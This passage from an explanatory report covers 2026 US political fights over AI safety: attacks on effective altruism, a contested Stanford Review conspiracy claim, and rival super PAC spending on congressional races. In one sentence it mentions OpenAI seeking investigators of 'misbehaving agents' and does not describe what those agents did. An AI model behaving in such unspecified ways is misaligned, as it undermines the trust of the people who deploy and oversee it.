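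Trump's officials responded by attacking effective altruism. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the department's head, Pete Hegseth, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that his under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology "dangerous". A White House memo described the movement as globalist and sect-like, according to an Axios story cited in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism.

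The officials were objecting to a set of beliefs and to one company, with which Hegseth's department was already in a bitter dispute. None of their statements relied on the fellows. They named the same movement as the 2023 coverage and also suggested that it had too much power.

The attacks don't seem to have worked very well, at least at first. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret and that it could explain them better. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also reported that he saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because people had become curious.

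In October The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed to have found evidence that all this was "premeditated". It argued that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face attack, an open letter from employees of AI companies, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. Its reporters traced the people involved through their funders, previous jobs, relationships and accounts on an effective altruism forum.

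Most of these links would exist even without coordination. Few organisations studied the risks of advanced AI before about 2022, and most of them depended on the same few donors. Anyone with ten years' experience in the subject has probably worked for one of these organisations. When OpenAI needed outside investigators who understood misbehaving agents, the obvious candidates were bound to have friends in effective altruism. A forum account is even weaker evidence of coordination, because anyone can open one.

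The method also connects opponents. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman is now a major donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns against "doomers". If shared funders put people in the same network, Brockman would belong to the one he is paying to defeat. Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, who also donated to the super PAC, both worked on the Stanford Review as students, but that does not prove that they arranged its article.

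The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, which came from an account less than a week old with no followers. Three accounts reposted it within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe. Somebody had clearly prepared the publicity, and some sympathisers may have known about it in advance. But people who leave a job to warn the public often arrange an interview first. Showing that the same people had also planned the open letter, the investigation or Amodei's essay would require messages or witnesses, and the Review produced neither.

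The Review's evidence about Congress is thinner. The newspaper noted that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced a bill on 23 July, by its count two days after the attack was disclosed, and that Anthropic ranked high among the sources of both men's campaign money. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates, so such rankings normally count donations from employees and company-sponsored committees. By the Review's account, Obernolte's bill amended an existing one, and he had released a long draft law on frontier models in June, before the attack, so a conspiracy to exploit the attack can't explain the work he had already done.

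The Review printed no replies from the people it named, and it conceded that their recommendations might reduce the danger. Lawmakers' alarm also had more obvious sources than the hidden influence of friends and donors, including open attempts to persuade them. The newsletter thezvi, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, credited a book about AI risk with persuading Representative Greg Casar. It also cited an account of about six members of Congress dropping in on a meeting with Nate Soares, one of the book's authors.

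Mowshowitz also argued against the older idea that AI companies promote fear to win favourable rules. If they did, he wrote, they would not discourage their employees from talking about extinction. The point about employees is a good one, but a company may want to control the message, and Amodei was free to publish his own views.

### Money on the other side

By 2026 the two sides were accusing each other of buying policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs backed by Meta, figures from OpenAI and allies of Trump said the "doomers" wanted regulation that would favour Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment. Safety advocates and critics of the technology industry replied that the companies were spending far more.

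The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reported that Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million on congressional races. Futurism's *Influencer Era* later reported that the group had raised more than that. The main group on the other side, Public First, had a target of $50 million, later $75 million, and received $20 million from Anthropic. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Public First's affiliated committees had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June.

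| Group | Main known backers | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale | Over $125 million raised |
| Meta's super PACs, for state races | Meta | $65 million planned |
| Build American AI | Offshoot of Leading the Future | $10 million advertising campaign |
| Public First and affiliates | Anthropic | $75 million target; $16.6 million spent by June 2026 |
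| Horizon, for comparison | Mostly donor-advised funds | $5.2 million spent in 2024 |

A super PAC can make a member of Congress afraid to vote for a bill, which a fellow can't do. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher rules, said members of both parties were scared that the AI industry would copy Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. Some of those candidates would have won anyway, but a nervous incumbent may still not want to take the risk.

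Leading the Future made little use of this argument in its advertisements, which covered subjects such as immigration and the cost of living, sometimes without mentioning AI. It spent $1.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had called for stricter AI safety rules, and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a contractor for the immigration authorities. Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, had co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had left the company because of its immigration work.

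Both sides also paid for online videos. An agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China, according to a Wired report that Pixel Envy quoted. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, planned to spend $100,000 a month on people making videos and other material about the dangers of AI.

Anthropic's $20 million also changes the argument about industry capture. In 2023 critics had to infer a company's interest in the safety movement from personal and financial ties. By 2026 Anthropic was openly spending money to support candidates who favoured stricter rules. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, told Michigan Public that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic's spending makes it harder for the safety side to present itself as a counterweight to corporate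 money, even if it has less of that money than its opponents.

Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project made the broadest version of the counter-charge, saying that AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Leamer replied that it was a "dangerous fantasy" to write rules while keeping the people who build the technology at arm's length. Chalfant (2026) quoted both in Semafor's *Debatable*, along with Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, who thought the real problem was that governments knew too little about AI to ask the right questions. Leamer's defence of industry experts would apply equally to the former OpenAI employee in Richard Blumenthal's office. The arguments for letting knowledgeable outsiders help, and for disclosing who pays them, are much the same whoever the funder is.

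### No sign of a congressional investigation

No committee appears to have investigated philanthropic funding of congressional staff, or announced plans to do so, by the start of December 2026. Ted Cruz came close in 2024 with a letter about RAND and Biden's executive order, but it concerned a think tank and the White House.

House Republicans have also questioned the funding of other nonprofits. In September 2026 the chairmen of the Ways and Means Committee and the select committee on China asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to look into suspected ties between the Chinese government and groups opposing data centres. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reported that the chairmen wanted to know whether donor-advised funds had concealed foreign money. Such funds also supplied most of Horizon's income in 2024, but the chairmen's inquiry was about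 campaigns against data centres, and nobody has suggested that Horizon's donors are foreign.

The House Oversight Committee was investigating payments to Democratic influencers, according to its *Comer Continues to Investigate Dark Money Group's Efforts*. The committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Violations of Political Lobbying Restrictions* describes a related inquiry into charities that lobby, but neither inquiry dealt with fellows.

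Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have other priorities. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its survey *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), expected them to examine companies' dealings with the Trump administration, including whether donors got favours in return. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is an ongoing collection of lawmakers' statements about what they plan to investigate. Its entries for late November cover Nvidia's chip exports, Google's dealings with schools and the technology companies that work for the Department of Homeland Security.

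An investigation would have to begin by asking senators of both parties why they had approved the fellows in their own offices.
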